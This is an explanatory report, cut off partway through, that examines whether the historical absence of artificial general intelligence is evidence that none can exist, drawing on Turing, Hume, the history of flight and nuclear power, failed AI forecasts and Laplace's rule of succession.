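# Does the past absence of artificial general intelligence show that none can exist?

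## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. A sceptic making the argument from past absence would conclude that no machine will ever match human intelligence across the board, because none has yet, although researchers have been trying since the 1950s.

Opinion about such machines has changed a good deal over that time. In the 1990s, a lean decade for the field, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase", the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The largest technology companies now name AGI as their goal. The sceptic's argument has persisted through these changes, partly because most of its words are vague. People who accept or reject it often have different machines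 in mind and mean different things by "will" and "can".

### AGI and smarter-than-human systems

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any operation that would otherwise need it. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel used it as a book title.

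In this report, an AGI is a machine system that performs virtually any cognitive task at least as well as humans do. A cognitive task is one of thinking, learning or communicating, such as planning a route, rather than a physical task such as climbing stairs. "Humans" means ordinary competent adults, so an AGI need not beat the best person in every field.

Other definitions of AGI differ mainly in which humans and which tasks they use as the standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult and gives a score from 0 to 100 per cent, based on the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts most economically valuable tasks. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post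 in the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses most experts as the human standard but includes only intellectual work that a person can do with a computer.

These choices change the answers a great deal, even between targets that sound alike. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and others, in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, looking at the same data under the same definition, still reach very different conclusions, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement.

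A smarter-than-human system, usually called a "superintelligence", is one that outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines the term in almost the same way. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) points out that writers often use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, which causes confusion.

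An AGI can fall far short of the best humans. Suppose a system keeps accounts, translates contracts, diagnoses illness and writes software about as well as a competent practitioner of each trade, and learns a new trade about as fast as a person would. It would be an AGI even if it lost to every chess grandmaster and proved no theorem that a leading mathematician would want to publish.

High performance without breadth doesn't qualify as AGI or superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, treats generality and level of performance as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. He concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. They don't meet the definition used here, which requires human-level performance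 as well as breadth. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, from superintelligence because it lacks breadth. They also set a far higher bar for superintelligence than the one above. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

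A sceptic could rule out both AGI and superintelligence by proving that no machine can reach the ordinary human level. Proving only that no machine can outdo the best humans at nearly everything would not rule out AGI.

### Intelligence and consciousness

When some people say "AGI", they are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious, as Agüera y Arcas put it to Musser. Intelligence here means what a system can do. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red as a person does.

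Measures of intelligence concern only how well a system performs. The most general is the Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a loose guide. It is a system's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks given more weight. Two systems that perform identically get the same score even if only one of them has an inner life.

The question is about intelligence, so even a sound argument that no machine can be conscious would not by itself show that no machine can be an AGI. It would also need the premise that some cognitive task requires consciousness. A few philosophers defend premises of this kind, but those premises need separate arguments.

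### Four conclusions that people run together

From "no machine has matched us so far", people draw at least four conclusions:

1. No AGI exists now.
2. Nobody will build one soon.
3. Nobody will ever build one.
4. Nobody can build one.

If nobody can build an AGI, then nobody has, nobody will soon and nobody ever will. The reverse inferences all fail. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is not here yet but could come by 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years. Someone who expects AGI around 2116 thinks it won't come soon but will come eventually. And people might never build an AGI even if they could, because governments might ban the work for good or investors might lose interest.

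The historical record bears most directly on the claim about the present, and even that claim has opponents at the end of 2026. AI systems do very well on many tests. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Whether any system is an AGI remains in dispute. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president said in September that AGI had arrived, without defining it, while One Useful Thing's answer is "almost".

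### Three senses of "can"

"Nobody can build an AGI" is the strongest of the four claims, and it has at least three readings.

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible, even though relativity rules it out. A four-sided triangle is logically impossible because a triangle has three sides by definition.

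Something is physically possible if the laws of nature permit it. A stock example in the philosophy of science is a solid ball of gold a mile across. No law forbids one, but nobody has ever made one or is likely to, since all the gold ever mined would fit in a cube a little over twenty metres along each edge. A mile-wide ball of pure uranium-235 has never existed either, but that is because a bare ball of the metal sets off a runaway nuclear chain reaction once it is about 17 centimetres across. Both balls are equally absent from the past, so we need physics to tell which one is possible.

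Something is feasible if it is physically possible and people could achieve it through deliberate effort. Landing people on the Moon was feasible in the 1960s but far from feasible in 1600, though it was physically possible at both times. Unlike physical possibility, feasibility changes with knowledge, money and tools, so a claim about it needs a date.

Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that gets the highest achievable Legg–Hutter score. AIXI is logically possible, because its definition is consistent, but no machine could be AIXI. It is incomputable, which means that no computer program can carry out its calculations exactly, however long it runs, so real machines can only approximate it. This doesn't show that AGI is impossible, because AGI only has to match humans.

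Published objections to AGI also mix these readings. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) marks several well-known definitions of AGI as "not consistent", partly on the ground that human cognition isn't general. This is close to saying that the word "general" makes those definitions contradictory. The objection doesn't rule out AGI as defined here, because a machine could match human ability even if that ability is a large bundle of specialised skills. The same paper marks another definition, which combines a wide range of tasks with performance at or above the human level, as "not feasible", on the ground that no such system can be built with finite resources. That is a claim that AGI cannot exist, but it rests on resource limits and would be just as strong or weak if nobody had ever tried to build one.

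### Induction and deduction

An argument from the record of past attempts is inductive: it infers a general or future fact from observed cases. In a valid deduction, by contrast, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if every lake in a valley freezes each January, and Long Lake is in the valley, then Long Lake must freeze each January.

Suppose someone knows only that Long Lake has frozen every January for sixty years, and infers that it will freeze next January. This is a reasonable induction, but one mild winter would make the conclusion false while leaving all sixty observations true. Inductive support comes in degrees and depends on facts outside the record. If a power station began discharging warm water into the lake last summer, the sixty observations would still be true, but they would no longer give much reason to expect ice next January. New information can weaken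 an induction in this way, but it cannot make a valid deduction invalid.

That the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow with certainty is a weak objection, because almost no belief about the future does. The question is how much the record supports each of the four conclusions.

### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is the standard way to put numbers on support of this kind. It starts from a probability for some hypothesis before the evidence comes in (the prior) and yields a probability afterwards (the posterior). The rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, is

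P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. What drives the result is how much more, or less, likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose an angler thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a pond holds a pike. She drags a net through the pond that would catch a pike 80 per cent of the time if one were there, and it comes up empty. Out of 100 such ponds, 50 would hold a pike, and the net would miss it in ten of them. The net would also come up empty in all 50 ponds without a pike. Ten of the 60 empty nets would therefore come from ponds with a pike, so the angler should lower her probability from 50 per cent to 10/60, or about 17 per cent.

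The size of the fall depends on how good the search was, because an empty net is strong evidence against pike only if the net would probably have caught one that was there. With a torn net that catches a pike only 10 per cent of the time, 45 of the fifty pike ponds would also give an empty net, and the probability of pike would fall only to 45/95, about 47 per cent.

The conclusion also depends on the angler's initial confidence. An angler who was 90 per cent sure there was a pike, because her neighbour had seen one, would still be about 64 per cent sure after an empty haul with the good net.

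Repeated failures are easier to handle with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each empty haul with the good net multiplies the odds that a pike is present by 0.2, which is the 20 per cent chance of an empty net with a pike present divided by the 100 per cent chance without one. Starting from even odds, two empty hauls reduce the odds to 0.04 to 1, a probability of just under 4 per cent. More empty hauls lower the probability further, but never to zero.

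That calculation assumes the hauls are independent. If the pike lives under a sunken log where the net cannot reach, every haul will miss it for the same reason, and ten empty hauls may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

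## The argument that what has never existed never will

In a 2013 post at Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan stated the sceptic's attitude plainly: "I'll believe it when I see it." He was writing about a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether a machine could keep raising its own intelligence until it left humans far behind. Caplan doubted this because people who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to get any smarter, and because self-reinforcing processes in the real world tend to level off. But his demand to see it first applies just as well to an ordinary AGI, which nobody had seen either.

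The argument from past absence treats the lack of any AGI so far as a reason to think that none is coming. This goes further than waiting to see an AGI before believing in one, since someone who waits might have no opinion until then.

### Never, so impossible

In its strict form the argument has one premise:

1. No AGI has ever existed.
2. So no AGI can exist.

The premise doesn't guarantee the conclusion, so the argument is invalid. In 1900 no powered aeroplane had ever carried a person, but it was possible for one to do so.

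A sceptic can make the argument valid by adding the premise that whatever has never existed cannot exist, but that premise is false. Everything that comes into existence has a first instance, so the premise would have ruled out steam engines in 1500 and mammals 400 million years ago. The same examples refute the weaker premise that whatever has never existed never will.

The argument resembles a respectable view, held by some philosophers, that every genuine possibility comes about at some time. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy called this the principle of plenitude. If this principle is true, anything that never exists is impossible. But the principle concerns all of time, and the record covers only the past. To use it, the sceptic would already have to know that no AGI will ever exist, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

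### Never, so unlikely

Most sceptics mean something more modest. Spelled out, it needs two premises that usually go unstated:

1. No AGI has existed so far.
2. *Effort*: people have tried in ways that would probably have produced an AGI by now if one were feasible.
3. *Similarity*: future attempts will resemble past attempts in the respects that matter.
4. So an AGI will probably never exist.

This inductive argument is a good one if the effort and similarity premises are true. Without the effort premise, the sceptic is in the same position as the angler with the torn net. Without the similarity premise, even thorough past attempts may be weak evidence about new ones, just as Long Lake's frozen Januaries were weak evidence that it would freeze after the power station had warmed the water.

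The similarity premise is much easier to defend over short periods. Most of next year's machines will be built on this year's designs, but nobody knows what machines will look like in 2126. So the absence of artificial general intelligence so far is stronger evidence that nobody will build it soon than that nobody ever will. The evidence that nobody can build it is weaker still, because something possible might never be built.

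### Turing on machines that will never do X

The best-known attack on the similarity premise is older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. One was a family of claims that machines may do everything you have mentioned, but you will never make one do X. He listed things people had proposed for X, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

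Turing observed that people usually offer no support for claims that machines will never do certain things, and he suggested where these claims come from. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, each has a very limited purpose and is useless for even a slightly different one, and none shows much variety of behaviour. "Naturally he concludes that these are necessary properties of machines in general," Turing wrote. He thought this reasoning was scientific induction, though largely unconscious, like that of a burnt child who avoids the fire.

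Turing then gave a reason to doubt the induction. Many of the limits people had noticed came from the very small storage capacity of the machines they had seen, so those limits would not apply to machines with more. Until shortly before he wrote, storage of even a thousand digits was very rare. The Manchester computer, one of the first working computers, held about 165,000 binary digits. Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion, some 6,000 times as many, to do well in a five-minute typed conversation. A phone with 128 gigabytes of storage holds about a thousand times Turing's figure.

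Turing had already seen people make the mistake of generalising from the machines they knew. A few years earlier, people who heard what digital computers could do, but not how they worked, often refused to believe it.

Turing argued that the works and customs of mankind are poor material for induction, and that "a very large part of space-time must be investigated" before the results are reliable. Otherwise we may reason like most English children, who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

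Turing's demand that induction cover a very large part of space and time is too strong if taken literally. Physicists have tested the law of gravitation in only a minute fraction of space and time, and nobody thinks they should withhold judgement until they have covered more. But Turing was talking about what people make and do, which varies between places and centuries in a way that gravitation doesn't. A more careful demand is that a sample should vary in whatever respects might affect the result. The English child who thinks everybody speaks English has heard an enormous number of sentences, all of them in England, and needs to hear people speak in another country rather than hear more sentences in the same village.

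Turing's diagnosis explains why people believe that machines will never do X, but a belief held for bad reasons can still be true. Showing that the sceptic has a poor sample removes a reason for thinking AGI impossible, but it isn't evidence that AGI is possible.

### The prince who had never seen ice

Two centuries before Turing, the philosopher David Hume discussed a similar case in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. An Indian prince who had always lived in a hot climate refused to believe the first reports he heard about the effects of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly". Water had always been liquid in his experience, so he was right to ask for very strong testimony before he accepted that it could turn solid.

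Hume added a qualification in a footnote. The inhabitants of Sumatra have always seen water flow in their own climate, so they should regard a frozen Sumatran river as a prodigy. But they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, and therefore they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there. Such cold is new to them, so observing water in it amounts to a new experiment, and the outcome of a new experiment is always uncertain.

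He also noticed why this case is so misleading. Water doesn't thicken gradually as it cools, but stays liquid down to the freezing point and then hardens. A careful prince could have tested water at every temperature from 35°C down to 5°C, found no stiffening, and become even more confident that water never hardens.

The samples in the two examples have different faults. The child's sample comes from one place, and French speakers already live a short distance away. The prince has seen water only within a narrow range of temperatures, and it changes abruptly outside that range. A sceptic about AGI could be making the prince's mistake if machines' abilities depend on their size or training, and if some abilities appear only past a certain point.

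The sceptic can fairly reply that French speakers and Russian winters already existed and travellers could report on them, whereas nobody has observed a machine that thinks as well as people do. The comparison shows that the sceptic can't be certain what would happen under untried conditions, but the believer has no experience of those conditions either. Believers therefore need strong evidence, as Hume thought the prince's informants did.

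In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Peter Millican (2025) points out a danger in Hume's approval of the prince who refused to believe reports of ice. If uniform past experience entitles us to reject reports of anything that conflicts with it, we should never accept testimony about surprising new phenomena, and science could not advance. In a footnote, Hume tries to avoid this result by classing ice as extraordinary rather than miraculous. Millican also explains that when Hume called uniform experience a "proof", he meant a very strong induction, and Hume allowed that such proofs differ in strength and can conflict with one another. So even on Hume's account, we would still have to weigh an unbroken record of machines that fall short against other evidence.

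### Which past cases count

The effort premise depends on which past attempts the sceptic counts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The same event belongs to many sets of cases, and each set can give a different probability.

The centuries before computers add almost nothing to the sceptic's case, though counting the whole of history makes it sound most impressive. For nearly all of the thousands of years without a thinking machine, nobody had a machine that could run a program, so nobody could try to program one to think. Charles Babbage designed a programmable machine, the Analytical Engine, in the nineteenth century but never finished it. Turing reckoned that it would have run about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer, which was itself slow for 1950.

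A better starting point is 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire launched AI as a field of research. Researchers have made real attempts in the seventy years since. How much those years count as evidence against artificial general intelligence depends on what the failed attempts lacked.

Earlier attempts may have lacked enough computing power. Estimates of the human brain's computation differ by many powers of ten, but a common figure is 10^18 operations per second. In 2022, Frontier in Tennessee became the first supercomputer to demonstrate that speed on the standard test. If a thousandth of that speed is enough, Roadrunner in New Mexico got there first, in 2008. On either figure, no researcher in the twentieth century had a machine that could match the brain's computation, so we can learn very little from the failures of that period about what happens with one.

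If AGI instead needs an insight that nobody has had yet, the early decades count for more, because someone could have had the insight in 1960 as well as in 2020. If clever people looked for it for seventy years and didn't find it, that would be some evidence that it is very hard to find or doesn't exist. But it is hard to tell a missing idea from a lack of computing power and data. Researchers described artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, in the 1940s. Most of them learned how well large networks could work only around 2012, when they had fast enough chips and enough data to train them.

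The narrowest choice is to count only machines of today's scale. These most resemble future attempts, but there are few of them, built by a handful of companies over a few years. They are also far from independent, because nearly all of the companies train large language models in much the same way. If that method has a hidden flaw, every attempt that uses it will fail for the same reason, even if a different method would work.

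A sceptic has to choose between a long record of mostly irrelevant attempts and a short record of relevant ones, and can't use a formula to make this choice. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives the chance of success on the next trial after a run of failures, but only once somebody has decided what counts as a trial.

Counting every machine so far as a failure also hides progress, because a pocket calculator and a program that can pass a medical exam both count as "not an AGI". Some items on Turing's list of things machines would supposedly never do, such as learning from experience and using words properly, seem much less convincing as examples now than they did in 1950.

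### Asking to see one first

A sharper form of Caplan's rule had appeared in an online argument three years before his post. *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, drew more than 500 comments. The SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity raising money to deal with the dangers of smarter-than-human systems. The poster complained that he couldn't distinguish its case from coherent fiction. He wanted to know what data its probability estimates were based on and why no third party had examined them.

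In the discussion that followed, one commenter said there were already reasons to think smarter-than-human intelligence was possible. The commenter added that nobody could point to such an intelligence existing now, but called that "evidence to which you would not be entitled".

In 2010 nobody could have built a smarter-than-human system even if such systems were possible, so the absence of one couldn't help anyone decide whether they were possible. Similarly, the lack of photographs of the far side of the Moon before October 1959 was no evidence that the far side had no mountains, because no spacecraft had yet been able to photograph it.

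But the commenter's reply addresses only part of the complaint. The poster had also asked for numbers, sources and outside review, which a charity can provide without first building a superintelligence. It is reasonable to demand good arguments that someone could build one, though not the finished machine itself.

The reply also gets weaker with time. Believers expected to see no AGI in 2010, so its absence then did not count against their view. If companies spend decades building machines with ample computing power and trying many different methods, and still produce no AGI, believers will need to explain why.

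### Flight, chain reactions and perpetual motion

The history of technology offers a test of the argument from past absence. At one time, nobody had achieved powered flight, a nuclear chain reaction or perpetual motion, and the first two turned out to be possible.

**Powered flight.** Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, written before anyone had flown one, said that theorists had often answered yes, but that in practice nobody had answered "except in the negative". The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a large government grant, but his machine fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December. Nine days after the second crash, Orville Wright flew for twelve seconds at Kitty Hawk.

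The most quoted sceptic was the astronomer Simon Newcomb. In his September 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he said that the answer depended first of all on scientific discoveries that nobody had yet made. Futility Closet's *Down to Earth* (2009) reprints his prediction that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect".

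Newcomb argued from a theory as well as from past failures. A newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, sets out the theory. If you enlarge a flying machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. A machine twice as long therefore weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the load.

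The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't rule out flight. The lift from each square metre of wing grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can carry the double load by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb knew that speed kept an aeroplane up, but he thought it made landing hopeless, since a machine that stopped would fall.

Newcomb's verdict was narrower than its reputation suggests, because he was judging what was feasible with the means of his day. He wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could make a practical machine for flying long distances. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, he also wrote that people in the twentieth century would quite likely see the natural forces that would let them fly between continents. Today in Science History quotes both remarks. He was wrong even about the means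 of his day, because the Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a small petrol engine. When Harry Atwood flew in stages from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of Newcomb's verdict. Birds had already given people a reason to doubt that flight itself was impossible.

**The chain reaction.** On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was speaking of the method he knew, firing particles at nuclei one at a time. Most particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released.

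The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and thought of a different method. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. He did not know which element would do this, and his first guesses were wrong. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, and on 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago started the first reactor.

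Fermi's group had built a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite beforehand, and the reaction died out in every one. Someone who only counted results would have predicted another failure. The physicists instead measured how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. The reaction sustains itself once that number reaches one, and they could calculate from their measurements how large a pile that required. Like the freezing point in Hume's example, this was a threshold, but Fermi had a theory he could use to locate it. Nobody has a comparable theory for AGI, so nobody can say whether today's machines are just short of a threshold or nowhere near one.

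Nuclear chain reactions had already happened in nature by 1933, although nobody knew it then. In 1972 French scientists discovered that natural uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained them about two billion years ago.

Since at least the twelfth century, inventors have been designing perpetual motion machines, which are meant to run forever and do useful work without any supply of energy. They have failed every time, and in 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to stop examining their proposals. In this case the pessimists were right, because such a machine would have to create energy from nothing. The law of conservation of energy, which physicists worked out in the 1840s, rules that out.

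The case of perpetual motion gives the sceptic some support, because it shows that a varied and persistent record of failure can point to a law of nature. The long record of failed machines was part of the reason physicists came to believe in the conservation of energy. Hermann von Helmholtz began his 1847 paper on conservation from the assumption that perpetual motion is impossible. But physicists are so confident in the law today because it has passed tests in heat, electricity, chemistry and nuclear physics, most of which have nothing to do with attempts to build perpetual motion machines.

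Counting past failures would not have distinguished the two possible machines from the impossible one in advance. People had failed for centuries to fly, just as they had failed to build perpetual-motion machines. Knowing how each machine would have to work did distinguish them. A sceptic who claims that nobody *can* build an AGI needs a principle comparable to the conservation of energy, which no machine could get around by being larger or better designed.

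People often draw a different lesson from Newcomb. *Newcomb's paper*, a thread on a physics mailing list, quotes William Beaty, who concluded that no disproof from theory and reasoning alone is completely trustworthy. That is true, but it applies to perpetual motion as well as flight, and the disproof of perpetual motion is about as trustworthy as anything in science. The inventor of any hopeless device can compare himself to the Wright brothers. *Historical Perspective*, for example, retells the story of Newcomb and the sensible people of 1900 who were sure that flight was impossible, and it appears on a website named after Bessler's wheel, an eighteenth-century machine whose inventor claimed that it ran for ever.

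### The record of the forecasters

Newcomb's prediction is famous because it failed. Hardly anyone tells stories about the professors who were right to turn away perpetual-motion inventors. A collection of refuted pessimists therefore shows that pessimists are sometimes wrong, but not how often. To find out, someone would have to list promised technologies before knowing which of them worked. That list would include fusion power. Physicists know from the Sun that fusion releases energy, and they have been trying to generate electricity from it since the 1950s, but no fusion plant has yet supplied a grid.

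Optimists about AI have also made poor predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year earlier, a program by William McCune had proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Even if that counts as an important theorem, both predictions came true nearly thirty years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from that.

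Turing, too, was wrong to expect that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed questions. Computers had more storage than he predicted well before then, but no program could do what he described. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI, had done it. When told to play a human character, it persuaded interrogators that it was the person in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations.

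Failed predictions like these are much stronger evidence about forecasters than about machines, so it is sensible to be more skeptical of the next confident date. If something predicted to happen by 1985 doesn't, that shows only that it didn't happen by 1985. It may still happen later, as the chess computer did.

Sceptics still argue from failed forecasts, usually to show that AGI isn't close. In 2025 one of them put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1 per cent, and cited several predictions by prominent people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, but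 this had not happened by September.

Later events weakened the second example. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its own software in May. The figure is self-reported, comes from one unusually keen user of AI, and is lower than Amodei had predicted. But a sceptic who took the missed date as a sign that AI was far from writing most of a company's code would have been wrong within a year.

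AI can also change a great deal in seven years. OpenAI published its first GPT language model in 2018, and in 2025 one of its successors solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Few people in 2018 would have thought this likely, and fewer still after reading a list of failed AI forecasts.

The 2025 sceptic cited failed forecasts but also gave reasons to expect diminishing gains from larger language models, such as a coming shortage of training text. Those reasons concern how the machines work, so whether they are right doesn't depend on what Simon said in 1965. The sceptic also expected researchers to find a better method than language models eventually, so the argument is only that AGI won't come soon.

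## How much a record of failure should lower the probability

The oldest formula for judging an unbroken record is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. In his example, someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years should give odds of about 1.8 million to one that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands why the sun rises. Because he meant the rule for people who know only the record, it is a natural way to put a number on the argument from past absence.

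### The rule of succession

Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance, p, of producing an AGI. Laplace started by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose we drop a marker at random on a line one metre long, and it lands p metres from the left end. We then drop a pebble at random on the line for each year of research. Each pebble has probability p of landing to the left of the marker, which counts as a success. Landing to the right counts as a failure.

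After n failures, the marker is the leftmost of n + 1 objects. The next pebble is a success only if it lands further left than all of them. It is one of n + 2 objects that all landed at random, so it has the same chance as any other of being the leftmost:

P(success on the next trial) = 1/(n + 2)

In the same picture, the first n attempts all fail exactly when the marker lands to the left of all n pebbles, which has probability 1/(n + 1).

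Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. Davidson started the count with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave him 64 failed years by 2020. The chance of success in the next year was then 1/66, or about 1.5 per cent. The chance of failure in all of the next sixteen years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80 per cent. So the rule gives about a 20 per cent chance that someone builds an AGI by 2036.

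### Why the rule never leads to "impossible"

After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 65/(65 + m) that the next m years will all fail too. This is 50 per cent for the next 65 years, about 6 per cent for the next thousand, and about 0.6 per cent for the next ten thousand. Because the chance shrinks towards zero as m grows, anyone who reasons only by this rule must believe that AGI will arrive if people keep trying for long enough, and would still have to believe it after a million years of failure.

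This belief comes from the starting assumption. Laplace spread his uncertainty evenly over infinitely many values of p, so the single value p = 0, at which no attempt can succeed, has a prior probability of zero. Updating on evidence multiplies the prior, so a prior of zero stays at zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, because in 1650 Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

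Philosophers of science ran into the same difficulty with general laws. Suppose a biologist has examined 1,000 ravens from a population of a million and found that all 1,000 were black. On Laplace's assumptions, the chance that the next raven is black is 1,001/1,002, but the chance that all million are black is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If the population is infinite, that chance is zero.

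The statistician Harold Jeffreys, who worked on the problem with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, thought this result absurd because scientists come to believe general laws after seeing a small fraction of the cases. He proposed giving the law itself some positive probability before looking at any cases. Each case that fits then raises that probability, and a long enough run of them can bring it close to certainty.

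The philosopher Rudolf Carnap accepted the result instead. In the system he favoured in 1950, a law about infinitely many things has probability zero whatever the evidence. He argued that people who rely on a law don't need it to be true everywhere. An engineer who uses the laws of mechanics to build a bridge needs them to hold only for that bridge, and perhaps for the others she will build in her lifetime.

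A sceptic about AGI who follows Carnap can conclude from the record that next year's attempts will probably fail, but not that all attempts must. If she follows Jeffreys instead, she can reach the stronger conclusion, provided she gave some probability to AGI being impossible before looking at the record.

### Putting 10 per cent on impossibility

We can start with a 10 per cent probability that AGI is impossible, meaning that no amount of trying would produce it. Davidson chose the same figure by intuition for his central estimate. We can also grant the sceptic that all seventy years from 1956 to 2025 were failures, although some people dispute this.

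In 1,000 imagined histories that begin in 1956, AGI is impossible in 100 and possible in 900. All of the first 100 reach the end of 2025 without an AGI. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of seventy years of failure in a row is 1/71, so only about 13 of the other 900 also reach that date without one. AGI is therefore impossible in 100 of the roughly 113 histories that match what has happened, which raises the probability that it is impossible from 10 per cent to about 89 per cent.

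This result would strongly support the sceptic, but it depends on an assumption that hardly anyone would accept, which is that the odds of success before the first trial are even. Epoch AI points out in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) that, under Laplace's rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Seventy years of failure would be very unlikely if those odds were right, which is why the calculation shifts so much probability towards impossibility.

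The answer also depends on the length of a trial. Under Laplace's rule, treating the same seventy years as seven decade-long trials raises the probability that AGI is impossible from 10 per cent to only 47 per cent, while treating them as 840 month-long trials raises it to 99 per cent. The history is the same in both calculations, but they make very different assumptions about how hard AGI is, since the first assumes even odds of success in the first decade, if AGI is possible, and the second assumes the same odds for the first month.

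### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson kept the general form of Laplace's rule but let the user choose four inputs. These include the year to start counting from and what counts as a trial, which for now is a calendar year. The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success you would have given the first attempt before seeing any failures. Laplace used 1/2, and Davidson prefers 1/300 for AGI.

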